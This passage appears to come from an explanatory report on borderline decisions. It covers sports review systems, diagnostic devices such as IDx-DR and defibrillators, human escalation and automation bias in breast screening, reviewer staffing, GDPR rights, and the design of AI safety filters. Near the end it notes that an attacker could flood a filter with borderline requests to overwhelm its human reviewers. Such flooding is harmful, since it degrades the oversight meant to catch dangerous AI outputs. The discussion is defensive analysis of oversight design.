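Football uses a version of the principle for judgments such as fouls. The 2026–27 handbook tells VARs to leave the "Referee's Call" alone unless it is a "clear and obvious error". That suits vague rules, because no measurement could settle whether a push was hard enough to be a foul. For offside, by contrast, the VAR disregards the original flag once a measured position is available.

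The principle is weakest when the official had no real basis for a decision. Collins defends asking umpires for an opinion on a distant catch that they couldn't see properly, because they would have had to decide without cameras anyway. The ECB does this in English domestic cricket, where the umpire's opinion stands if the replays are inconclusive. For a disputed boundary, however, the ECB avoids guesswork with a fixed default. The third umpire awards no boundary if the footage can't show whether the ball reached the rope.

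A rule change in 2025 extended this deference further. If an umpire gives a batter out caught but the review shows that the ball hit only the pad, the third umpire checks for lbw. CricZop's *ICC Playing Conditions Updated* explains that this check used to start from "not out", but now the original "out" carries over, so an umpire's call means that the batter is out. The rule protects an lbw judgment that the umpire never made, because an umpire who believed that the ball had hit the bat would have ruled out lbw.

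Deferring to the umpire can also preserve bias. Suppose an umpire faces 100 appeals against each team in which the ball would only have clipped the stumps, and gives out 60 of the visiting batters but 40 of the home batters. All these decisions are in the umpire's call zone, so the gap would remain even if the players could review every one. In 2020, when the pandemic made travel difficult, the ICC let umpires from the host country umpire international matches and gave each team an extra unsuccessful review, since some of the umpires might be less experienced. The extra review could correct more clear mistakes, but not bias in marginal decisions. The Marylebone committee judged the umpiring in that period to be of a good standard.

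A fixed tolerance doesn't depend on anyone's first impression. The Premier League's 5 cm tolerance favours whichever team is attacking, and since every team attacks, the benefit is spread fairly evenly over a season. Designers of systems outside sport can't count on this, because the same people may be on the unfavoured side every time.

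## Withholding a verdict and testing again: medical devices

A tennis match can't continue until somebody has the point, so in sport every close case has to be settled immediately. Medical decisions can often wait, so a device can withhold its verdict until someone has tested the patient again.

### Retinal screening without a clinician

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, blinds more than 24,000 Americans each year, and fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. A device called IDx-DR lets primary care clinics do the screening themselves. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and within seconds software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease. No specialist looks at the pictures. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorized in any field of medicine.

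In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system at 10 primary care practices on 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider and more detailed images with a different camera, and three expert readers graded them by majority vote. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder. An outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company from accessing it until the trial ended.

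Of the 852 patients whom the experts could grade, 819 (96.1%) got a verdict from the device. It flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease, a sensitivity of 87%. It cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't, a specificity of 90%. (Sensitivity is the share of diseased people that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people that it clears.)

A later device, AEYE-DS, needs only one photograph per eye. According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* (2022), the device flagged 53 of 57 diseased patients, cleared 370 of 405 healthy ones and gave a verdict for 99.1% of patients. With so few diseased patients, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 83% to 97%, so the trial doesn't establish that AEYE-DS finds more disease than IDx-DR. According to the title of a company release, AEYE Health's *AEYE-DS Clinical Trials Published* (2026), 99% of images were usable across portable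 and tabletop cameras.

### Unreadable pictures and borderline eyes

IDx-DR has a third output, "insufficient quality". Before the diagnostic software runs, a separate program checks the focus, exposure, colour balance and field of view of the photographs. If they fail, the operator retakes them up to three times. If they still fail, the operator widens the pupils with eye drops and gets three more attempts. In the trial, 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs and 24% needed the drops.

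The device's labelling in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018) warns that a patient who still has no result may have sight-threatening disease and must be retested immediately or see an eye specialist. In the trial, 10 of the 33 patients with unreadable photographs (30%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24% of the patients who got a verdict. A clinic that treated "no result" as "no disease" would have sent those ten patients home.

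If the photograph is clear, the diagnostic software compares its result with a preset disease threshold and reports either "detected" or "not detected", even when the result is close to the threshold. A patient just below the threshold is told to come back in 12 months, the same advice given to a patient with a perfectly healthy retina.

IDx-DR gives no result when it can't read the photograph, but it still gives one when the case is borderline. Retaking the photograph can fix blur, but it adds little information about a borderline eye. To settle that case, the clinic would need other evidence, such as a wider image, a specialist's opinion or an earlier follow-up visit.

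The device's misses in the trial seem to have been mostly borderline cases. The threshold for "more than mild" is level 35 on the standard severity scale, and the device flagged every patient at level 43 or above. The FDA accepted the risk of false negatives partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so the next screening offers another chance to catch it. That argument depends on patients coming back, and many don't. A "borderline" output with a follow-up at six months might catch some of the missed cases sooner, though the clinic would have to do more screening.

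Other systems abstain on close calls. Xi (2026), in *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection*, describes a model by Nguyen and colleagues that looks for swelling at the centre of the retina in three-dimensional scans. In a real screening programme, its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity were all above 90%, and it flagged uncertain cases for a specialist. Referring uncertain cases works only where a specialist is available, and IDx-DR exists largely because specialists are often unavailable.

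Some groups of patients may also be more likely to have missing results. In the IDx-DR trial, 73 people couldn't be included in the accuracy figures. Of these, 48% had a clouded lens or one that the experts couldn't grade, compared with 10% of everyone else. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the rest. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but in a simple comparison of those two shares, a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in a thousand. The device isn't necessarily the cause, since 40 of the 73 were missing the experts' grade, but designers should still check which patients get no result.

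### Defibrillators can't wait

An automated external defibrillator (AED) reads the heart's electrical signal through pads on the chest and advises a bystander whether to give a shock. The shock can stop ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. A missed shock and an unneeded one can both kill. The FDA's approval summary in Innolitics' *Philips HeartStart FR3 Defibrillator* (2020) lists death or permanent injury as possible harms of a missed shock, and cardiac arrest as a possible harm of shocking a patient who still has a pulse.

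Abstaining can't protect the patient here, because if the device gives no advice, the bystander gives no shock, just as after "no shock advised". For a patient in ventricular fibrillation, abstaining therefore has the same effect as a false negative. Waiting can harm other patients too, since rescuers usually have to stop chest compressions while the device analyses the rhythm.

The American Heart Association set targets for these devices in a 1997 statement by Kerber and others. It sorts heart rhythms into those that need a shock, those that must not get one, and an intermediate class in which the benefit of a shock is uncertain. ManualsLib has the manual of a marketed device that uses the same classes, and a Philips manual on ManualsOnline lists the targets:

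| Rhythm | Correct advice | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation (at least 0.2 mV from peak to peak) | Shock | Over 90% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers) | Shock | Over 75% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% |
| Asystole, or almost no electrical activity (under 0.1 mV) | No shock | Over 95% |
| Other rhythms that a shock won't help | No shock | Over 95% |
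| Fine ventricular fibrillation (0.1 to 0.2 mV) and slower ventricular tachycardia | Uncertain | None |

The strictest target protects people with a normal rhythm, whom a shock could harm most. The targets also have lower confidence limits, such as 87% for coarse fibrillation, so a maker can't meet them with a lucky result on a few recordings.

These targets are still in use. HMP Global Learning Network's *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* notes that national and international standards adopted them. *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of cardiac arrest in children, applied the general targets because there are none for children. The Philips device in the FDA summary comfortably exceeded most of the targets, scoring 98.7% on coarse fibrillation and 100% on all the rhythms that must not get a shock. It passed more narrowly on ventricular tachycardia,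 with 78%.

Testers use the intermediate class, but the device has no matching output. Makers report how their devices handle these rhythms, but no result counts as a failure. In the field, the device still has to advise a shock or not, so the maker decides the hardest cases by choosing a cut-off. According to eMedicine, the amplitude cut-off has to be low enough to detect fine fibrillation but high enough to avoid shocking asystole or electrical noise.

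Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system*, studied a Schiller defibrillator that Paris firefighters used on 285 patients. The device advised a shock in 75% of the analyses that showed fine fibrillation. The standard doesn't specify a correct decision for that rhythm, so the figure can't be called good or bad, but a buyer can learn from it that the device usually advises a shock in these cases.

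A low cut-off also has risks. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes an inappropriate shock given to a 47-year-old man. The defibrillator had misclassified small waves from the upper chambers of his heart as ventricular fibrillation. Its cut-off was 0.08 mV, lower than in other devices and below the 0.1 mV at which fine fibrillation starts in the 1997 classes.

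### Pausing for a cleaner signal

Some defibrillators have a third output, which they use to get better evidence within seconds. Chest compressions distort the electrical signal, so a device that analyses the rhythm during compressions makes more mistakes. The Stryker LIFEPAK CR2 classifies each reading as "shockable", "non-shockable" or "pause needed". In the last case, rescuers stop compressions and the device analyses the clean signal. Didon and colleagues calculate from an earlier study that a pause was needed in 30% of analyses.

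The Schiller device, by contrast, gives only a yes or a no during compressions. Compressions continue after a no, but a yes triggers a pause for a second analysis that takes five seconds. The device advises a shock only if the second analysis is also positive.

This removed almost all the false alarms. During compressions, the device wrongly flagged 117 of 1,465 analyses in which the patient had asystole or another rhythm that a shock wouldn't help. The second analysis corrected 114 of them. It also rejected 6 of the 380 cases of true fibrillation that the first analysis had caught, so sensitivity fell from 92.9% to 91.4%. Patients whom the device missed at this stage would normally get another analysis within about two minutes. (Two of the researchers work for Schiller, and Didon holds the patents.)

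The second analysis is so effective because it runs after the compressions have stopped, and the compressions presumably caused most of the false alarms. A second analysis of the same noisy signal would probably have repeated many of them.

### Troponin and the patients in between

Emergency departments use a three-way rule for suspected heart attacks. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood, and high-sensitivity tests can measure very small amounts of it. The European Society of Cardiology's one-hour protocol has separate cut-offs for each maker's test. For Roche's troponin T test, they are:

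| Decision | First sample | Change after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out | Below 5 ng/L, if the pain began more than three hours ago | Not needed |
| Rule out | Below 12 ng/L | Less than 3 ng/L |
| Rule in | At least 52 ng/L | Not needed |
| Rule in | Any level | At least 5 ng/L |
| Observe | Everything else | Everything else |

In European validation studies, roughly a quarter of patients were placed in the observe group, and about one in five of those were having a heart attack. At that rate, doctors should neither send the whole group home nor treat everyone in it for a heart attack, so the protocol calls for a third blood sample at three hours and an ultrasound scan of the heart.

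The second sample helps by showing whether the level is changing. People with heart failure or kidney disease can have raised troponin for months. A patient at 20 ng/L might be one of them, or might be in the first hours of a heart attack, and measuring the first sample more exactly wouldn't distinguish the two. An hour later, a level of 27 ng/L would rule in a heart attack, while 21 ng/L would leave the patient under observation.

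A measured change is noisier than a single reading because both samples contribute errors. If each has a standard uncertainty of 1 ng/L and the errors are independent, the difference between them has an uncertainty of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 ng/L. A patient whose true level hadn't moved would then show a rise of 3 ng/L or more about 2% of the time. A designer who adds a rule about change therefore has to work out a separate grey zone for it.

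### When repeating a test helps

Repeating a test reduces only the part of the error that varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose each reading has a shared error with standard deviation s, which is the same every time, and a fresh error with standard deviation r. The standard uncertainty of the average of n readings is

√(s² + r²/n)

With a systematic error s = 3 and a random error r = 4, one reading has an uncertainty of 5. Averaging four readings lowers it to 3.6, but no number of repeats brings it below 3. A pulse oximeter that reads too high because of a patient's skin pigment will read too high again on the next attempt.

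The same limit applies to yes-or-no verdicts. IDx-DR missed 12.6% of diseased patients in its trial. If its errors were independent from one test to the next, a clinic that tested everyone twice and referred anyone with at least one positive result would miss only 1.6%, but the share of healthy people with a false alarm would rise from about 10% to 20%. If both tests always made the same errors, the second would change nothing.

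IDx's repeatability study suggests that repeat tests of the same patient mostly share the same errors. Three operators, using two cameras, put 24 patients through the whole procedure ten times each. Half the patients had the disease. If errors had been independent and as frequent as in the main trial, about 7 of the 24 would have received the same verdict every time. Instead, 23 did, and the other received one "detected" and nine "not detected" results. These patients may have been clearer cases than average, which would also make their verdicts more stable. AEYE-DS was similarly consistent, giving different verdicts in 2 of 132 repeated pairs.

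Makers advertise this consistency, which is useful because a patient's result shouldn't depend on who takes the photograph. But it also means that a device that wrongly clears a patient will probably do so again if the patient is photographed again. The FDA's rules for retinal devices therefore forbid makers from assuming, without good reason, that several samples from one patient are independent.

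Retesting can help when the patient's condition changes or the first reading was a fluke. *Recognition of Pulseless Ventricular Tachycardia Through the Second Analysis* describes a hospital patient whose AED first classified a dangerous rhythm as non-shockable. The second analysis classified it as shockable, and the patient's circulation returned soon after the shock. This is a single case, but it supports the usual practice of analysing the rhythm again every couple of minutes instead of relying on the first non-shockable result.

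The rule also has to specify in advance how to combine the results. If a clinic repeats only the positive tests and accepts the first negative, it biases the outcome toward clearing people. With independent errors, a test with 87.4% sensitivity would clear a third of diseased patients within three attempts. IDx-DR avoids this problem because the operator retakes photographs for poor quality, before the device gives a verdict on the disease.

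### Counting the cases without a verdict

A device that can abstain can also look more accurate than it is. Suppose a test gives three results: positive, negative and equivocal. Of 100 diseased patients, 76 test positive, 20 are equivocal and 4 test negative. Of 900 healthy people, 770 test negative, 90 are equivocal and 40 test positive. The accuracy depends on what happens to the 110 equivocal results:

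| Treatment of equivocal results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 76/80 = 95% | 770/810 = 95% |
| Counted as errors | 76/100 = 76% | 770/900 = 86% |
| Counted as positive | 96/100 = 96% | 770/900 = 86% |
| Counted as negative | 76/100 = 76% | 860/900 = 96% |

The maker could advertise 95% for both, although the test failed to identify nearly a quarter of the diseased patients. For this reason, the FDA's statistical guidance on diagnostic tests advises against discarding equivocal results. The agency's rules for retinal devices also require the labelling to report performance for each output.

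Counting every equivocal result as an error gives a useful lower bound. But no clinic would see both figures at once, because sensitivity is 76% only if doctors treat equivocal patients as healthy, and specificity is 86% only if they treat them as diseased. The last two rows describe policies that a clinic could follow.

An update to IDx-DR shows how this can affect a comparison. The maker replaced the program that checks image quality and ran the new version on the photographs from the original trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022) gives the results:

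| | Original version | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a verdict | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| Sensitivity, missing verdicts left out | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Sensitivity, missing verdicts counted as errors | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Specificity, missing verdicts left out | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Specificity, missing verdicts counted as errors | 85.9% | 85.5% |

The new version looks slightly better if the missing verdicts are left out and slightly worse if they count as errors. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, a maker that reported only the figures that leave out missing verdicts could improve them with each update by rejecting more of the difficult photographs.

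The number of missing verdicts can also be uncertain. In the 2022 filing, 31 patients had no verdict, including 5 with the disease, while the published trial had 33, including 10 with the disease. Counting those ten as errors would lower the original version's sensitivity to 83%. If clinics follow the labelling and refer everyone without a verdict, the ten reach a specialist, and 88% of diseased patients get a referral.

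Researchers can also remove difficult cases before they score the device. Didon and colleagues had three physicians label the heart rhythms, and excluded any rhythm the physicians couldn't agree on. Those rhythms are probably among the hardest for a defibrillator to classify too.

Following each abstention to its outcome is more informative. In the study that Didon and colleagues reanalysed, the LIFEPAK defibrillator analysed 110 cases of ventricular fibrillation during compressions. It immediately classified 90 as shockable, prompted a pause in 15 and missed 5. Leaving out the pauses gives a sensitivity of 95%, and counting them as misses gives 82%. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* takes the first approach and reports 96% for "definitive classifications". After the pause, the device correctly identified all 15, so 105 of the 110 patients' rhythms (95%)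 led to shock advice, though in some cases a few seconds late.

The figures agree here because the follow-up happened immediately and worked every time. A referral to a specialist is less certain. In the example with 100 diseased patients, suppose the clinic refers all 20 with equivocal results, half of those 20 never attend, and the specialist makes no mistakes. The specialist finds 10 of them, and the whole programme detects 86% of the diseased patients.

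## Sending doubtful cases to a person

A clinic that refers unclear cases to a specialist is using escalation. Escalation helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the machine on the doubtful cases, many of which are hard for people too. The reviewer may be more accurate because they have better judgment or evidence that the machine lacks. They also need time to look at each case and the power to overrule the machine.

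### Human accuracy near the line

Tennis officials don't meet the first condition. *Perceptual uncertainty and line-call challenges in professional tennis* (Mather, 2008) analysed player challenges and estimated that players and line judges were uncertain about where a ball bounced by less than 40 mm, with line judges more reliable than players. Baselines and service lines were harder to judge than side and centre lines (University of Sussex, 2008). Hawk-Eye's mean error, by comparison, was 3.6 mm.

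*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* reports that, before players could challenge calls, officials were wrong on about a third of balls that landed within 20 mm of the line and on fewer than a tenth of those 20 to 100 mm away. If their errors were normally distributed and unbiased, the first rate implies a standard uncertainty of about 22 mm. An official with that uncertainty would be right 59% of the time on a ball that landed 5 mm from the edge, compared with 87% for a camera system with a standard uncertainty of 4.5 mm. Having the official decide the machine's close calls would therefore produce more errors.

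### Breast screening, from simulation to trials

Radiologists are better placed than software to decide doubtful cases, since they can compare a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones and order more tests. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, although the great majority show no cancer. Software that decided the clear cases would free much of the radiologists' reading time for the doubtful ones.

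Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, called this "decision referral" and simulated it on past German mammograms. The software classified mammograms scoring below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious. For those in between, the simulation used a radiologist's recorded decision. On mammograms from two clinics that had supplied no training data, the software alone did worse than the average radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. The combination exceeded the average radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0, with the software correctly classifying 63% of examinations as normal on its own. Software that is less accurate than radiologists overall can therefore still be more accurate on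 the cases it doesn't refer to them.

The simulation counted only cancers that screening had found, and it didn't include radiologists' reactions to the software's output. Vara, which makes the software, paid for the study. Google DeepMind (2023) announced a related system, CoDoC, which learns from past cases when to rely on a diagnostic model and when to defer to clinicians. On past British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than two readers with arbitration, while missing cancers at the same rate and reducing clinicians' work by 66%.

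Researchers have since tried such software in working clinics. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German PRAIM study, in which 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use Vara's software. The software tagged clear cases as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist passed a highly suspicious one as normal. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the main result of Sweden's MASAI trial, in which software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the Scottish GEMINI study, which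 used software to catch cases that two human readers had passed as normal.

In a fourth study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader of old mammograms with Google's software. They then had 22 human readers, working in pairs, make new decisions on the cases that needed arbitration.

| Study | Women | Who made the final decision | Cancer detection, with and without software | Reading work |
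|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and colleagues | 461,818 | Radiologists, in every case | 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000 women | 57% less if nobody read the "normal" cases (modelled) |
| Gommers and colleagues | 105,934 | Radiologists, in every case | 80.5% and 73.8% of cancers | 44% less in an earlier analysis |
| de Vries and colleagues | 10,889 | Human readers, in every case | 117 and 106 cancers | 6% more as used; up to 31% less with simulated triage |
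| Warren and colleagues | 45,602 | A pair of readers, if the first reader and the software disagreed | 49.2% and 48.0% of cancers found within 39 months | About 40% less time (estimated) |

None of these studies let software clear a woman without a human reader. The Swedish software came closest because it controlled how much scrutiny each case received. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, it assigned about 90% of examinations to a single reader.

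The Swedish trial is the strongest evidence because it assigned women at random and counted interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and include those that screening missed. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with the software and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial makes it unlikely that the software increases interval cancers by more than 18%.

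PRAIM wasn't randomized, and some radiologists preferred to use the software for cases it had already tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically. They also modelled fully automating the "normal" cases, which would have kept detection 16.7% higher than without the software and reduced recalls for further tests by 15%.

In the group read with software, radiologists found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 women whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. Full automation would have missed those 20. The radiologists may have missed others, because they could see the tag and read these cases quickly. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation in which the loss was greater. Triage could have cut human reading by about 70%, but would have missed 2.7% of the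 cancers that screening detected.

A much larger test has begun in England and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### When the reviewer overrules a correct machine

Warren and colleagues followed the women for 39 months, so they could check the reviewers' decisions against cancers that appeared later. If a recall by either the first reader or the software had been enough, screening would have caught 65.4% of the cancers, with a specificity of 88.2%. After arbitration, it caught 49.2%, with a specificity of 96.8%. The reviewers spared about 3,860 healthy women a recall and turned away about 117 women with cancer, a ratio of 33 to 1. Arbitration was worthwhile if missing one of these cancers was less than 33 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Many of the missed cancers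 would have been hard to confirm at the time.

The reviewers decided not to recall 93 women with cancer whom the software had correctly chosen to recall. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women. The software had marked at least one cancer in the right place in 48 of them. In the other 36 it had not, which gave the reviewers a reason to distrust it.

Extra evidence may have misled the reviewers too. Earlier mammograms were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all cases that went to arbitration with the software. In GEMINI, reviewers dismissed 1,290 of the software's 1,345 additional alerts, and in more than half of these they cited earlier images that showed no notable change. That is usually a good reason to dismiss an alert, but a slow-growing cancer can also look much the same from one mammogram to the next.

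### Automation bias

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, and follow the machine when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

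Following a suggestion saves effort and can also protect the person who follows it. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* discusses work on bail decisions by Albright (2026), who found that recommendations for leniency changed judges' decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same. A judge who follows a recommendation to release a defendant has some protection from blame if the defendant later reoffends.

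Automation bias is particularly damaging in the grey zone, where the machine's suggestion is least reliable. Suppose the suggestion is right in 60% of escalated cases and a reviewer working alone would be right in 80%. If the reviewer copies the suggestion half the time, half the reviews the operator pays for add no independent judgment, and overall accuracy falls to 70%. When the suggestion is wrong, the reviewer corrects it only 40% of the time.

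### Hiding the score until the reviewer has judged

Hiding the machine's output completely keeps it from swaying the reviewer, but the reviewer may then overlook something that the machine detected. PRAIM and GEMINI both had people judge the case first and brought in the machine's output afterwards. In PRAIM, the alert appeared only after the radiologist had judged a case unsuspicious, and it showed where the suspicious area was. The radiologist then kept or changed the verdict. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They weren't following every alert, but only later follow-up can show how many of the rejected ones were correct.

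In PRAIM, radiologists saw the "normal" tag before they read the examination. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The tagged cases were probably easier, but Eisemann and colleagues think the tag may also reduce unnecessary recalls through automation bias. Relying on the tag in this way is helpful as long as it is almost always right.

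GEMINI hid the software's result until the two readers had reached a decision, through arbitration if necessary. If the software had flagged a woman they decided not to recall, reviewers looked at her case again with the software's marks visible. They recalled 55 more women, 11 of whom had cancer. Four of those 11 had already been through arbitration.

Neither study compared readers who saw the output early with readers who saw it late, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, showing the output late takes little extra effort, and an operator who stores both the first and the final judgment can count how often reviewers switch to the machine's answer and how often they were right to switch.

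Reviewers know the machine was unsure about an escalated case because it is in their queue. Operators can weaken that cue by mixing in clear cases with known answers, which also let them measure each reviewer's accuracy. If reviewers see a score, a less precise one may be better. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* cites Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), who found that suitably coarse risk information can lead to better decisions than precise scores.

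### How umpires changed when a machine could overrule them

Reviewers also respond to the consequences of being wrong. Tennis records show how an official's judgment can shift, although there the machine reviewed the people, which is the reverse of escalation. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (earlier titled *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*) covers 698 men's matches, 109 of them played before players could challenge calls.

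Before players could challenge calls, officials wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm out. Once players could challenge, that share rose by 8.6 percentage points, while the share of balls up to 20 mm in that were wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points. A likely reason is that when Hawk-Eye reversed an "in" call during a rally, the point was over, but when it reversed an "out" call, the umpire had already stopped play and had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, in front of two players with opposite interests. After a public reversal, officials also tended to avoid the same mistake on their next close calls in that match.

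The threat of reversal didn't make officials careless. Their error rate within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance, but on serves within 20 mm it rose by 7.3 points, from about 32%. With Hawk-Eye's corrections included, errors within 100 mm fell from 13.9 to 9.0 per 100 calls, so the system as a whole improved. The comparison wasn't randomized, and when the researchers used only tournaments they had observed both with and without challenges, the shift was in the same direction but smaller, and could have been chance.

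The same thing could happen to people who review requests to an AI model. If their manager investigates every harmful request they let through but never looks at the harmless ones they block, they will probably learn to block doubtful requests. The manager should check samples of both allowed and blocked requests.

### Staffing the queue

Suppose a filter makes 10 million decisions a day and 0.2% of them, or 20,000, are in the grey zone. Reviewing those cases at three minutes each takes 1,000 hours, which requires about 167 people reviewing for six hours each. If reviewers work five days a week and the filter runs for seven, the operator needs about 233 people, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

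The number of cases sent to reviewers depends on the width of the grey zone, which can change after launch. GEMINI's software recommended recall for 14.6% of women, while the researchers had expected 13.0% based on an earlier study at the same site. With the same relative error, the filter would send its reviewers 22,500 cases a day and require 187 people on duty. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography software needed its threshold recalibrated when it ran at 12 British sites, because the incoming images differed from earlier ones.

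If the operator has only 150 reviewers, they can handle 18,000 of the 20,000 daily cases. The backlog grows by 2,000 cases a day, and after a month a new case waits more than three days. The reviewers could instead keep up by cutting their time per case by a tenth, to 2.7 minutes. But on a day when the volume triples, even the full staff of 167 would have only one minute per case. An attacker could cause such a day by flooding the filter with borderline requests.

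Queues also form when there are enough staff on average, because cases arrive unevenly. For a single reviewer with random arrivals and cases of varying length, a standard formula gives the average time from arrival to decision:

average time = s / (1 − ρ)

Here s is the average review time and ρ is the share of the reviewer's time spent on cases. If reviews take three minutes, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is 15 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and an hour at 95%. A large team that shares one queue has much shorter waits, but it still needs some spare capacity.

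Hurried reviewers tend to accept whatever outcome takes the least work. In GEMINI, additional reviews of up to 30 seconds led to a recall in 0.8% of cases, compared with 16.7% for reviews of one to two minutes. Easy cases take less time, so this doesn't prove that haste caused the dismissals, and three of the 11 extra cancers were found in the quickest reviews. But if review times fall while the caseload rises, and reviewers rarely disagree with the default outcome, the operator should suspect that they are no longer examining the cases.

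Skilled reviewers may be too scarce or expensive for escalation to be worthwhile. Warren and colleagues report that Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs. In their study, the software halved the number of first and second readings but raised arbitrations by 53%, and they assumed an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* warns that the new English trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

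An operator with too few reviewers can escalate only the cases where review is expected to prevent the most harm, or hand some back to the user, as some coding agents do. The operator also has to decide what the system does if time runs out before anyone reviews a case. The system can take whichever action is expected to do less harm, as long as the record shows that no person reviewed the case. If the log lists such cases as reviewed, the people who could fix the shortage of reviewers won't see it.

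### The legal right to a person

The law sometimes requires a human reviewer. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

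A system can still fall under the rule when a person is added at the end. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies credit scores to banks, makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a bank draws strongly on in deciding whether to lend. SCHUFA had argued that the banks made the decisions. Guidance from European data protection authorities adds that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, so someone who routinely approves the machine's answer doesn't count as a reviewer.

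Britain has since loosened its version of the rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions if people can contest them and obtain human intervention, but sets tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22 that would let companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision.

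Blocking a single request to an AI model probably isn't significant enough for these rules to apply, but refusing a loan or a benefit usually is. Where the rules do apply, the right to have a person review the decision doesn't depend on how close the case was. Someone the system rejected with 99% confidence can ask for a review too, so an operator who hires enough reviewers only for the doubtful cases will have too few. If one in a thousand of the 10 million decisions led to a request, reviewers would have another 10,000 cases a day, which at three minutes each would take 83 more people.

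## Borderline cases in AI safety filters

People can review only a small share of a busy safety filter's decisions, so AI developers mostly handle doubtful cases automatically. In the basic design, a classifier scores a text, and the system blocks it if the score is above a threshold. The text can be a user's request, the model's reply, or the model's proposed action on someone's computer, such as deleting files.

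Replies are hard to screen because users see them while the model is still writing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses filters that rescore a reply as it grows and can stop it partway. A single erroneous score could cut off a harmless answer, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores over neighbouring words.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

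Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 994,900 |

Only about 2% of the blocked requests are harmful. On a test set that was half harmful, more than 99% of the same filter's blocks would be correct, so the mix of texts matters here as it did for calibration. Catching every harmful request would barely change the 2%, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to 17%.

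A filter can be worth having even if most of its blocks are wrong. This filter prevents 99 harms and wrongly blocks 5,000 requests, so it is better than no filter if a harm is more than about 50 times as bad as a wrongful block. That ratio is an average over all blocked requests, but where to set the threshold depends on the requests that score near it. If 4,000 of the blocked requests score just above the threshold and 9 of them are harmful, blocking that group causes about 443 wrongful blocks for each harm prevented.

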